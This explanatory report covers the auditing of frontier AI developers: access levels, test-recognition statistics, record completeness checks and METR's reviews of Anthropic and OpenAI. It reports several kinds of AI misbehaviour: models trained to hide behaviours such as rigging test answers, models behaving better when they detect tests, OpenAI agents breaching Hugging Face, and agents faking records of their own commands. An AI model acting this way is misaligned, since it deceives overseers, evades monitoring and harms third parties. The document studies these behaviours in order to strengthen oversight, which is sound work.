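Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using an AI investigator instead of human teams, and their results suggest the opposite. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if one of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

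With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write a variety of opening passages, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

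The investigator often had the right evidence but misinterpreted it. One target model secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A white-box tool identified features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator's questions remained general ones about puzzles and code. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might have made better use of the evidence. The most successful black-box tools also allowed much more than a normal chat window does, such as writing the start of the target's reply or making the target produce the user's next message. An auditor who has black-box access only through the public product may have none of these options.

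### Models that recognise tests

Even if the developer is honest, black-box results can mislead because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model might detect that the company in a task doesn't exist and behave better than it would with a real customer.

In the earlier example of the twenty tests, ten clean results drawn at random made the auditor 88% confident that the model was safe. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises three in four tests and passes every one it recognises. Its failure rate drops from 20% to 5%, and it passes ten tests in a row with probability 0.95^10, or 0.599. The likelihood ratio falls from 7.6 to 1.4, and the auditor should be only 58% confident. Twenty clean results would raise that to 65%, compared with 98% before. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results is evidence of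 safety.

The possibility that a model recognises a test mainly weakens exculpatory results. A failure is still incriminating, because the model did the forbidden thing even though it may have recognised the test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and proposes that auditors train probes to predict from activations whether a model is in a test or in real use. If the probes keep doing better than chance, the model has the information it needs to behave differently in tests, although it may not use it.

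Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), published with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on black-box tests for risks such as deception. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model. Removing passages that described the situation as a possible test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

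An auditor who reads only a model's reasoning will miss some cases in which the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test recognition in the activations of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model put into words. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to activations as well as raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo argues that if a developer can run such tests, outside evaluators should be able to as well.

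Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from the access it asks for, but its argument is sound except where it asks evaluators to assume that test recognition materially affects every black-box result. In the o3 experiment, the ordinary test seriously understated the rate of covert actions, by almost half, but still revealed the problem. Apollo also obtained the o3 figures by editing the model's written reasoning, which required more than black-box access but not access to the weights or activations.

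White-box methods can also produce false incriminating evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' activations to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. An auditor who alters activations to keep a model from recognising a test would need to check that the alteration did not cause any misbehaviour that followed.

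### Three levels of access

Auditors and developers have lacked a common way to describe how much access an audit involved. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each including everything in the one below. They treat model access, information about the model and time separately, since a developer may provide plenty of one but little of another.

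| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, versions saved during training, a version without refusals, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, log-probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor sets, direct access to the filters |
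| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, list and performance of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings of the deployed system | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

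Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as black-box access, although it reveals more than the final answer. An auditor's report should therefore list what the auditor received, not just label the access "black-box". They believe developers could offer Access Level 2 now without much risk to security. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more than a week. These judgements rest on public information, and companies may have given some evaluators more than they announced.

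Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For example, even an auditor who has all the training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor from the model's outputs. The swapped-response experiment supports this view, because no number of queries made up for the missing access. For the fairness gap, though, more queries helped more than access to the model's internals. A developer may therefore have a good case for refusing white-box access in an audit of discrimination, but a poor one in an audit of deception.

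### What the model cannot show

An auditor cannot find an abandoned test by examining the model. If engineers stopped an evaluation halfway because the early results looked bad, the weights are the same as if they had never begun it. The final model also doesn't show how earlier checkpoints, the versions saved during training, behaved. One of them may have deceived its testers until further training removed the deception or merely made it harder to see. Access Level 1 includes checkpoints, but the developer can choose which ones to hand over unless the auditor knows which ones exist.

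Access to the model also doesn't reveal management decisions. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor cannot learn a developer's reasoning from the trained model, although much of US law takes intent into account. Their example is Facebook, which in about 2017 weighted emotional "reactions" five times as heavily as "likes" when it ranked posts in users' feeds. The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An outsider who tested the ranking system might have noticed that it favoured posts that made people angry, but would have needed the company's documents, or an interview with one of the data scientists, to find out that Facebook knew about the problem.

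## Which records and staff must an auditor reach, and how can it tell that something is missing?

Documents and interviews can show what a developer knew and did, but an auditor needs rules about which documents it may see and which staff it may interview. Several groups proposed such rules in 2026. They largely agree on which kinds of record an auditor needs and differ mainly on whether every audit needs all of them.

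### The main proposals

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues sorted the information a company could share into four domains: models, systems, governance and operations. Besides access to the models, they want auditors to have incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. Auditors would interview staff about anything the documents don't cover well. Information about governance helps an auditor decide how much to trust the other documents, because it shows who wrote them and what their incentives were.

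An auditor's access to records and staff depends on the AI Assurance Level (AAL), a measure of how confident the auditor can be in the audit's findings. Each of the four levels includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Length | Records and staff | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Written statements by the company, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
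| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of training and test logs, compute records, decision records, past incidents, interviews across several teams | Careless safety practices, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, safety-related messages, all relevant staff | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
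| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, inspections and interviews at short notice, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

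Their claim that an AAL-2 audit can detect cherry-picked results is only partly true. At that level, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests. If the company reported the best of many attempts at a test, a repeat would probably score lower and raise suspicion. But the auditor can't repeat a test that the company left off its list.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), from the research institute GovAI, is about outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Charnock also led the proposal for three levels of model access. The paper lists seven questions for developers and evaluators to settle in advance: what the evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they alert to a serious problem.

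Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine at least the monitoring and permissions of internal agents and the alignment of the models. The evaluators would be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would take serious problems to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and as a last resort to a government body. They would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If they asked for more, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

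The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September and signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. It allows an exception for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. Its other four conditions are that evaluators are independent, come from several organisations with different expertise, are open about their methods and findings, and are protected from retaliation.

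They also want such conditions to become formal standards, and give AEF-1 as an example. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, and says that METR staff contributed to it. According to the letter, METR, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce were early adopters. All three are evaluators, so their adoption does not bind developers.

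METR proposed on 14 October 2026 that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

The three proposals from September and October all include conversations with staff and disclosure to readers of limits on the evaluators' access. They differ more from the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, whose AAL-1 auditor might receive little more than written statements and a few interviews, while the letter's signatories want employee-like access for every embedded evaluator. This is partly because the letter covers only embedded evaluators, while the assurance levels are meant for all frontier audits, including short ones.

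The proposals also set different standards for access. Equal access with employees is convenient, because an auditor can ask whether the developer's risk team has a certain record and, if so, request it too. But the auditor then misses whatever that team doesn't know about, which may include a test that another department abandoned. An AAL-3 auditor would not have this problem, because it can examine any system, process or decision. The rule Charnock and colleagues propose for further requests falls in between, since the auditor can go beyond what the risk team sees but has to know what to ask for.

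### What each kind of record can show

Charnock and colleagues divide an embedded evaluator's sources into infrastructure, staff and documents, and argue that most assessments will need all three. Testing a monitoring system shows how well it works today, but not how staff handled its alerts last month. Documents may record how staff handled them, but only from the writers' point of view. Staff know about habits and shortcuts that nobody wrote down, but may be reluctant to talk about them.

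| Record | What it can show for the developer | What it can show against the developer | How it tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results, including abandoned runs | The model passed every test that staff began | Staff stopped a test after bad early results, or reported only the best attempt | Nobody writes up an unfinished run, or the files stay in one engineer's folder |
| Agent logs | Agents kept to their tasks | An agent used a password or a system that its task did not require | A crash cuts the log short, or agents run outside the tools that keep logs |
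| Incident reports | Staff found the cause quickly and fixed it | The same failure keeps coming back, or the company denied in public what it knew | Staff settle the matter in a chat, or file it as an ordinary bug |
| Drafts of risk assessments | Reviewers' objections made the final version more cautious | A warning in an early draft is absent from the final version | Authors overwrite old versions, or reviewers object only in conversation |
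| Decision records | Managers delayed a release until a safeguard worked | Managers waived a safety rule to meet a deadline | Managers decide before the meeting, or lawyers withhold the minutes |
| Staff messages | Engineers raised problems freely and got answers | Staff doubted a claim that the company was making in public | Software deletes old messages, or staff switch to private channels |
| Interviews | Staff describe the same procedure as the written policy | Staff describe routine exceptions to the policy | Managers pick the interviewees, or staff fear for their jobs |

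Most ways that records go missing require no bad intent. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' isolated environments had been reset or the runs had ended early. Existing logs can also be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had faked records of their own commands.

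Staff may abandon a test for innocent reasons, such as a fault in the test or a shortage of computing power. The auditor should ask why they stopped it and when they recorded the reason. A reason that an engineer wrote down before seeing any results is much more convincing than one she gives the auditor a year later.

Staff messages are probably the hardest records for a developer to share. Channels often mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy. Charnock and colleagues also warn that staff may censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see. An auditor who reads everything could therefore end up with less evidence than one who reads only messages about particular incidents. The narrower approach is a reasonable compromise, as long as the auditor chooses the incidents.

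Developers also have legal reasons for caution. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court ordered the company to hand over a report by its security consultant. A developer may fear that incident reports or board minutes will be harder to keep out of court once an auditor has them.

### How to find the gaps

At the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues call for several safeguards against selective disclosure: compute accounting, random samples of logs, comparisons of public and private documents, and protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. Reserving compute accounting for those levels makes sense because it is technically difficult. But an auditor could sample logs or compare documents even in a three-week AAL-1 audit, where the risk of selective disclosure is greatest.

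Suppose the developer in the earlier example claims that no AI agent acted outside its authorised scope last quarter. It gives the auditor logs of 200,000 agent sessions, which show no violations. The figures are invented, but the auditor could use the same checks at a real company.

**Record retention.** The auditor first has to stop records from being deleted. If the company's chat software deletes messages after 30 days, the first 60 days of messages will be gone by the end of a 90-day quarter. So before the quarter begins, the auditor should find out how long the company keeps each kind of record and ask it to suspend deletion where necessary. Companies have good reasons to delete records, including privacy and the risk of theft, so the request should specify which records to keep and until when.

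An AAL-4 audit would also require tamper-evident logs. In a common design, each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters or removes an entry, the later codes no longer match. The auditor needs to keep a copy of the latest code, because otherwise the developer could change an entry and recalculate the codes after it. The auditor can use these codes to detect changes to existing entries, but not to find actions that the system never recorded.

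**An inventory of models and tests.** Next, the auditor asks for a list of every model that ran as an agent, everywhere it ran, and every test of its behaviour, including abandoned ones. It then compares the list with records the company keeps for other purposes, such as the schedule of jobs on its computers and the passwords it issued to agents. If the job schedule shows 212,000 agent sessions and the logs show only 200,000, for example, the testing team may have run its agents outside the usual tools, and nobody thought to include those sessions.

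Such an omission can matter a great deal even when it is small. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which agents broke into Hugging Face. The percentage alone would have reassured an auditor, who might have seen the problem by asking for a list of activities without these monitors.

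Compute accounting is better at finding hidden training runs than hidden tests. A large training run uses enough computing power to leave a visible gap in the company's totals, but an hour-long test does not, so the auditor also needs the list of individual jobs.

**Random samples.** The auditor now picks 300 of the 212,000 sessions at random and asks for the full log of each. It has to draw them from the job schedule, because a sample drawn from the log folder can't include sessions that are missing from it. It should also ask to receive the logs within hours, which leaves little time to edit them.

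If 1% of all sessions had no log, the probability that all 300 sampled sessions had one would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if the developer produces all 300 logs, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are missing overall. But 1% of 212,000 is 2,120 sessions, and a violation in any one of them would refute the claim. If someone had deleted one log, the chance of that session being in the sample would be 0.14%.

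Random samples are good at revealing careless record-keeping but are unlikely to catch someone who removed one embarrassing file. The auditor can improve its chances by checking every session in which an agent had unusually wide permissions. A violation would do the most harm in these sessions, and checking them all would be manageable if there were 500.

A model's lineage is the record of how it came about, including its earlier versions, the data used at each stage and the products built on it. The auditor starts from a model that ran as an agent and works backwards, asking at each stage which versions existed and what tests staff ran on them. If a test report mentions a version that isn't in the inventory, the auditor can request that version's records.

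A model's behaviour can change a good deal between versions. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. To check the authorised-scope claim, the auditor would want to know whether an earlier version had acted outside that scope in tests, and what the developer changed before giving agents access to its systems.

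Tracing also guards against what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", auditing a company's best-behaved system while overlooking a riskier one. For example, an in-house version of a model may have wider permissions than the public product. At AAL-2, auditors would also confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, using statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's output that help to identify it.

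**Public and private documents.** The auditor looks for the internal evidence behind each safety claim that the developer has published. It also checks whether the main findings of the internal report appear in the public one. Turner and colleagues made a similar comparison for antidepressant trials.

In the example, the company's website might state that no agent acted outside its authorised scope, while the internal report concludes that no agent did so "in monitored sessions". Earlier drafts might show when the company dropped that qualifier, and messages might show why. Even if a press officer cut it only because it sounded like jargon, the public claim would still be stronger than the evidence for it. A difference between the two documents isn't always incriminating, since the public version may leave out details that would help an attacker.

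**Private interviews.** The auditor picks interviewees from the organisation chart or the list of on-call engineers. Unlike PwC's auditors in Shanghai, it doesn't give managers their names. Open questions are likely to work best, such as which incident took up most of an engineer's time last quarter, which tests her team stopped early, and where she would look if she were checking the company's claim.

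The auditor can also use the answers to estimate roughly how much is missing from the official records. Suppose interviews turn up 20 occasions on which an agent did something unexpected, and only 12 of them have an incident ticket. The ticket system seems to capture about 60% of such events, so if it contains 45 tickets of this kind, the true number of events is probably closer to 75. It may be higher still, because staff are more likely both to remember a serious incident and to file a ticket for it. Few of the 75 may be violations, but the estimate shows that the absence of a ticket is weak evidence that nothing happened.

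An auditor may also be unable to publish what it learns in interviews. According to thezvi, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor in that position should use interviews mainly to find records it can cite.

### Whistleblowers as a source of evidence

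The other checks depend at least partly on records that the developer keeps, but a whistleblowing employee who knows that somebody deleted a log can tell the auditor which one to ask for, without waiting for an interview. The public learned from a whistleblower what Facebook knew about posts that drew angry reactions.

Brundage and colleagues want both bounties and protected channels for employees to report through. At AAL-4, the bounties would reward people who disclose theft or computing power the company has not accounted for. An employee who reports a hidden training run may lose her job and her shares in the company, and a bounty could offset some of that loss. It could also attract weak or malicious reports, which take time to investigate and may damage an innocent company's reputation.

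A whistleblower's report is usually a lead that the auditor needs to check, because the employee may have seen only part of what happened or have a grudge against her manager. Suppose she says that an agent got into the billing system on 14 May. An auditor with a right of access can look up the session, the agent's permissions and that day's messages, which may confirm her account or show that a manager had approved the access. An auditor without that right must ask the company for the records, and the company may then work out who reported it.

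A lack of whistleblower reports is weak evidence in the developer's favor. Suppose five employees know about a deleted log, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The probability that nobody reports it is 0.90^5, or 59%. If nobody makes false reports, silence is then about 1.7 times as likely when there is nothing to report as when a log has been deleted. The ratio drops to 1.1 if only one employee knows. Colleagues may also discourage one another from speaking, which would weaken the evidence further.

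Auditors may themselves need to blow the whistle. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements between developers and evaluators preserve any legal right to do so, so confidentiality terms don't block a protected disclosure when the agreed channels have failed. They note that the parties may disagree about how to reconcile such rights with secrecy.

### When there is too much to read

Full access is of little use if the audit team cannot read the records it receives. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach involved about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on a message board the agents had used. Reading the message board alone, at ten seconds an entry, would take one person about 3,300 hours, or 83 weeks of full-time work. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six.

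They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and the analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model usage fees. That is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. The study covered only one incident, with a known victim and fairly clear questions. Checking a claim about every agent session in a quarter would involve far more material.

Jacob Krell, an executive at the security firm Suzu Labs, made a similar point about the six METR employees who now have access to Anthropic's systems. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that "employee-level access means employee-level volume", and that a team which also designs its own tests will spend most of its capacity keeping up with that volume. This is an opinion based on his experience of security audits, not a measurement,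 but the Hugging Face investigation suggests that he is right to worry.

An auditor could use AI to sort the records and read only what the software selects. Charnock and colleagues describe using AI graders to score a large number of transcripts for misaligned behaviour while people inspect a smaller sample. The auditor then needs to estimate how much the graders miss, which it could do by hiding 50 invented violations among the real logs. If the graders find 40, they probably catch about 80% of similar violations, though perhaps fewer of the kinds that nobody thought to invent. The auditor should not rely solely on the developer's own model, because a model may overlook or even conceal the misbehaviour of its copies.

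An auditor can also reduce the number of records to review by starting from a claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. To test the claim that agents stayed within their authorised scope, an auditor could look first for records that would refute it, such as those showing an agent using a password issued for another task, and ignore most of the company's files.

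The drawback is that the developer's claims then limit what the auditor looks for. If the company hasn't mentioned agents that contractors operate, an auditor that checks only the company's claims may never examine those agents. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to find such "unknown unknowns" as well. An auditor could reserve perhaps a fifth of its time for records it picks at random or because something an employee mentioned seemed odd.

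More time and better tools would also help. An evaluator who visits for three weeks may spend the first learning how the systems work, while a permanent one learns which logs matter and which alerts are routine. Brundage and colleagues want developers to provide tools for searching logs and governance records, technical support and enough computing power. Providing these takes money and staff time, but much less than having engineers answer every question by hand.

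A developer that opens all its files to an auditor can still bury an incriminating one among a million others, intentionally or not, and later point out that the auditor had access to it. Adding a disclosure duty to the access right would help, because the developer would have to draw the auditor's attention to the incidents, abandoned tests and internal objections that it knows count against its claims. The auditor could then focus its completeness checks on whether the developer had left any out.

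## What were outside reviewers shown in the reviews completed so far?

Much of what the public knows about the evidence developers show outsiders comes from seven reviews METR published between October 2025 and November 2026. In five, METR assessed risk reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little danger. The other two are the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers four companies, and the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The table compares the terms of four of these reviews.

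| Review | Who set the questions | What METR received | What METR lacked | Who controlled redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic, through its claims; METR added a checklist | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, written answers, interviews | A way to verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power | Anthropic, with public comment from METR |
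| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | METR | Internal models with raw chains of thought, information on capabilities and monitoring | Any hold on a company that wanted to leave | Each company, for its own information |
| Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | METR and OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' message board, talks with nine researchers | The main model, direct access to OpenAI's data | OpenAI, except for the scope and terms |
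| Automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic, through its claim about a threshold | Training and computing data, scores of unreleased models, interviews | Unrestricted access | Anthropic, except for METR's overall conclusions |

### Who chose the questions

When an outsider reviews a risk report, the developer has already decided what to argue. Anthropic wrote its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because the models were unreliable at long tasks and could not consistently hide their reasoning on complex ones.

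METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists ten assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities could be. This item worked like a small disclosure duty, because Anthropic could not honestly confirm it while withholding something important that METR had not thought to ask about. But METR could not publish the answers, so readers don't know whether Anthropic confirmed every item.

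METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the Hugging Face investigation. They covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The first six closely resemble questions METR had proposed publicly the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was a fair question but also the most likely to produce an excuse for the misbehaviour.

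OpenAI also set the dates for the review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and the transcripts supported this. The agreement also excluded any assessment of the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. METR could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not judge whether the incident was part of a pattern or whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

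### Evidence that arrived after a second request

In two of the reviews, the developer's first response was wrong or incomplete, and METR found out by asking again.

The first case concerned how Anthropic had trained Opus 4. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its chain of thought without behaving any better. Anthropic initially told METR that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR used the corrected answer in one of its main objections, that Opus 4 might have learned to hide misaligned reasoning.

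Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR, and Anthropic itself corrected its first answer. But an auditor that had accepted that answer would have relied on false exculpatory evidence, even though the developer was cooperating.

METR also tried to check the answers with staff who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one of these interviews by publication, and it found no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, because if one in five relevant employees had known something that contradicted the answers, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would have had an 80% chance of missing it.

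In the second case, the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research began work at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they were unsure how OpenAI had put the data together and how much was missing.

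On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the broader set, saying that reconstructing the complete data would take much longer. It also invited the investigators back for two more days.

During that visit they checked whether their transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the check with roughly 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

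OpenAI then supplied a set of about 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the old one, and invited the investigators back. They repeated the check and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the enlarged set. They learned only then that agents had faked some records of their own commands. Since one of the seven questions was whether agents had concealed their actions, a report based on the earlier transcripts could have been seriously incomplete.

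The gap probably resulted from how OpenAI searched. It assembled the earlier transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion, as a security team naturally would, but found the later ones with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators could measure the gap because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. From the transcripts alone, they could not have told that most of the activity was missing.

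### Limits on what METR could examine

Goyal and colleagues cite the terms of the Hugging Face investigation as an example of an auditor's limited authority. The investigators confirm these terms in their own report: three researchers, six days, seven agreed questions, no queries to the main model, and a right for OpenAI to redact non-public information. They add that, according to OpenAI, its own researchers could not query the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack, but it meant that the investigators had only records to study for about 95% of the agents involved.

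METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the attack, read most of those records. It found that the GPT-5.6 Sol readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so their summaries may have been too charitable. METR did not notice any of the readers lying, but was not confident that it would have. OpenAI raised METR's usage limits for the model and switched off filters that had blocked the analysis.

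According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, each of the four companies shared its models and answered a detailed questionnaire for the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. The questionnaire was an efficient way to ask every company the same things, but the companies supplied the answers themselves. For Anthropic, METR could also draw on test attacks that one of its employees had run against the company's monitoring. METR had no comparable exercise at the other three companies.

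METR's longest stay was at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic had stated in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one year. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic invited METR to examine this claim, and METR received far more access than it had expected, though not unrestricted access.

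Anthropic had reported in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model that the company's progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR arrived at 1.9 because it included models Anthropic had not released. An outsider with only the public models would have got the lower figure, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8).

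The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR knew these models by different codenames from the ones used inside Anthropic. Substitute names protect secrets if a report leaks, but they also make it harder for an auditor to match a model to a test report or an employee's remark, and so to notice that a model is missing from the list.

### Who controlled the redactions

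Anthropic made only small redactions to its pilot sabotage report and marked each one in the text. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. METR judged that they were, since the redacted details could have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. Anthropic also had the right to check METR's review for confidential information before publication, and requested no changes.

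The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could redact or anonymise their own non-public information but had no right to approve the report. They saw a draft a week before publication. METR said that, apart from what it noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It called this a subjective judgement and said some interesting supporting details were missing. To protect its relations with the companies, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider particularly relevant.

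OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except a general account of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. METR's private version had more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of those it had to remove. METR again stated that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing. It acknowledged that while negotiating the text, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

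A statement by METR that a developer redacted nothing important covers only what METR saw and could not publish. METR could truthfully make that statement even if there were documents the developer never showed METR.

In the November report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to a German version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted information. METR also included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

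Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His argument is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and a reader cannot tell how much each reason contributed to the decision.

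### What counted against the developers

METR agreed with the pilot report's main conclusion that the risk of sabotage was very low. It had three significant objections but thought none of them would change that conclusion. An earlier draft of its review had contained six. Anthropic addressed many of METR's points before publication, which improved the report but also meant that the public saw a stronger case than METR first received.

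In 2026, METR instead published both its original and its updated reviews. For Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a revised document it received on 3 March. In May, it did the same for Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR (2026) advised readers to use the original review of that claim, because it assessed the report as Anthropic had first submitted it. Publishing both reviews takes little extra work and preserves evidence of what the auditor found before the developer fixed it.

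The updated May review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk could still have been as low as Anthropic believed. METR's review of 20 October, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, seems to have been similar. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

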